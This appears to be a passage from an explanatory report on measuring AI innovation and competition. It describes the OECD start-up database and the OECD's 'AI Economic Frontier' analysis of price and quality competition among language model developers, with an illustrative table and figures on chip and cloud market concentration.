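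The main sources for the OECD's start-up database are Crunchbase and Dealroom, two commercial databases of start-ups and investors (IO+, *OECD launches startup database tracking 4.5 million companies*, 2026). The OECD linked them to Orbis, to worldwide patent filings and to trademarks from the US, EU and Japanese offices. Crunchbase is strongest on the United States and Dealroom on Europe. About 30% of the start-ups are outside North America and Europe.

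This design could solve two problems with the 2021 study. Researchers could select AI start-ups from their company descriptions and count how many own no patents or trademarks, which isn't possible in a study that starts with patents and trademarks. They could also use acquisition dates to classify a company such as DeepMind as a start-up until Google bought it and as part of an incumbent afterwards.

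The OECD's *Start-up driven innovation and growth* reports that start-ups often patent much less after another company buys them, and that the buyer's own patenting doesn't rise to make up for it. So when a large company buys a promising AI developer, the total number of new AI patents can fall.

Start-ups often enter the database only when they raise money or launch a product, so IO+ warns that the figures for 2023 and 2024 are probably incomplete. The database covers start-ups in all technologies but leaves out long-established companies. It could show how many AI start-ups exist and how they raise money, but not what share of AI development they account for.

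### The market for AI models

OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, measures competition between developers of language models. It uses an "AI Economic Frontier", which consists of the models with the best performance available at each price. Quality comes from an index of common benchmarks, and price is the cost per token (a short piece of text) for customers who use the model through the cloud. In mathematical terms, model $j$, with quality $q_j$ and price $p_j$, is on the frontier if there is no other model $k$ with

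$$q_k \ge q_j \quad \text{and} \quad p_k \le p_j,$$

where at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

Suppose one developer charges $10 for a model that scores 80, a second charges $2 for one that scores 70, and a third charges $3 for one that scores 65. The first two models are on the frontier because each is the best at its price. The third isn't, because the $2 model is better and cheaper.

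The number of developers on the frontier rose from two to eight in three years. They include large technology companies and newer AI specialists. A developer usually stays on the frontier for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Customers may still pay more in total because AI agents use far more tokens per task.

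This is good evidence of competition in quality and price, but it doesn't show that sales are spread evenly. Eight developers could be on the frontier while one of them made 80% of the sales. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic (dominated by a few firms) and notes that market share data are hard to obtain.

The number of firms that develop AI, their shares of AI patents and their shares of sales are separate quantities. A few invented events show how they can move independently:

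| Event | Firms developing AI | Largest owners' share of AI patents | Largest sellers' share of model sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 start-ups open and file no patents | Rises | No change | Little change |
| A laboratory with no patents wins half the market | No change | No change | Rises |
| A leading patent owner files 5,000 more AI patents | No change | Rises | No change |
| Many small universities file AI patents | No change | Falls | No change |

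A company's share of trademarks can differ widely from its share of a market. NVIDIA tops the trademark list with only 2.5% of the total, but the OECD cites an estimate that it had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in 2023. Three companies had 74% of the cloud market in the same year. Developers of AI models depend on both markets, so competition between developers could weaken even as their number grows. For instance, a cloud company that also develops models could favour its own or bundle them with its other services.

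The market data fit the 2021 study's description of AI developers as start-ups or large incumbents quite well, but differ from it on which countries lead. The OECD finds that developers in the United States and China account for the overwhelming majority of leading models. Japan and Korea, which the 2021 study groups with them, have many AI patents but a much smaller role in this market.
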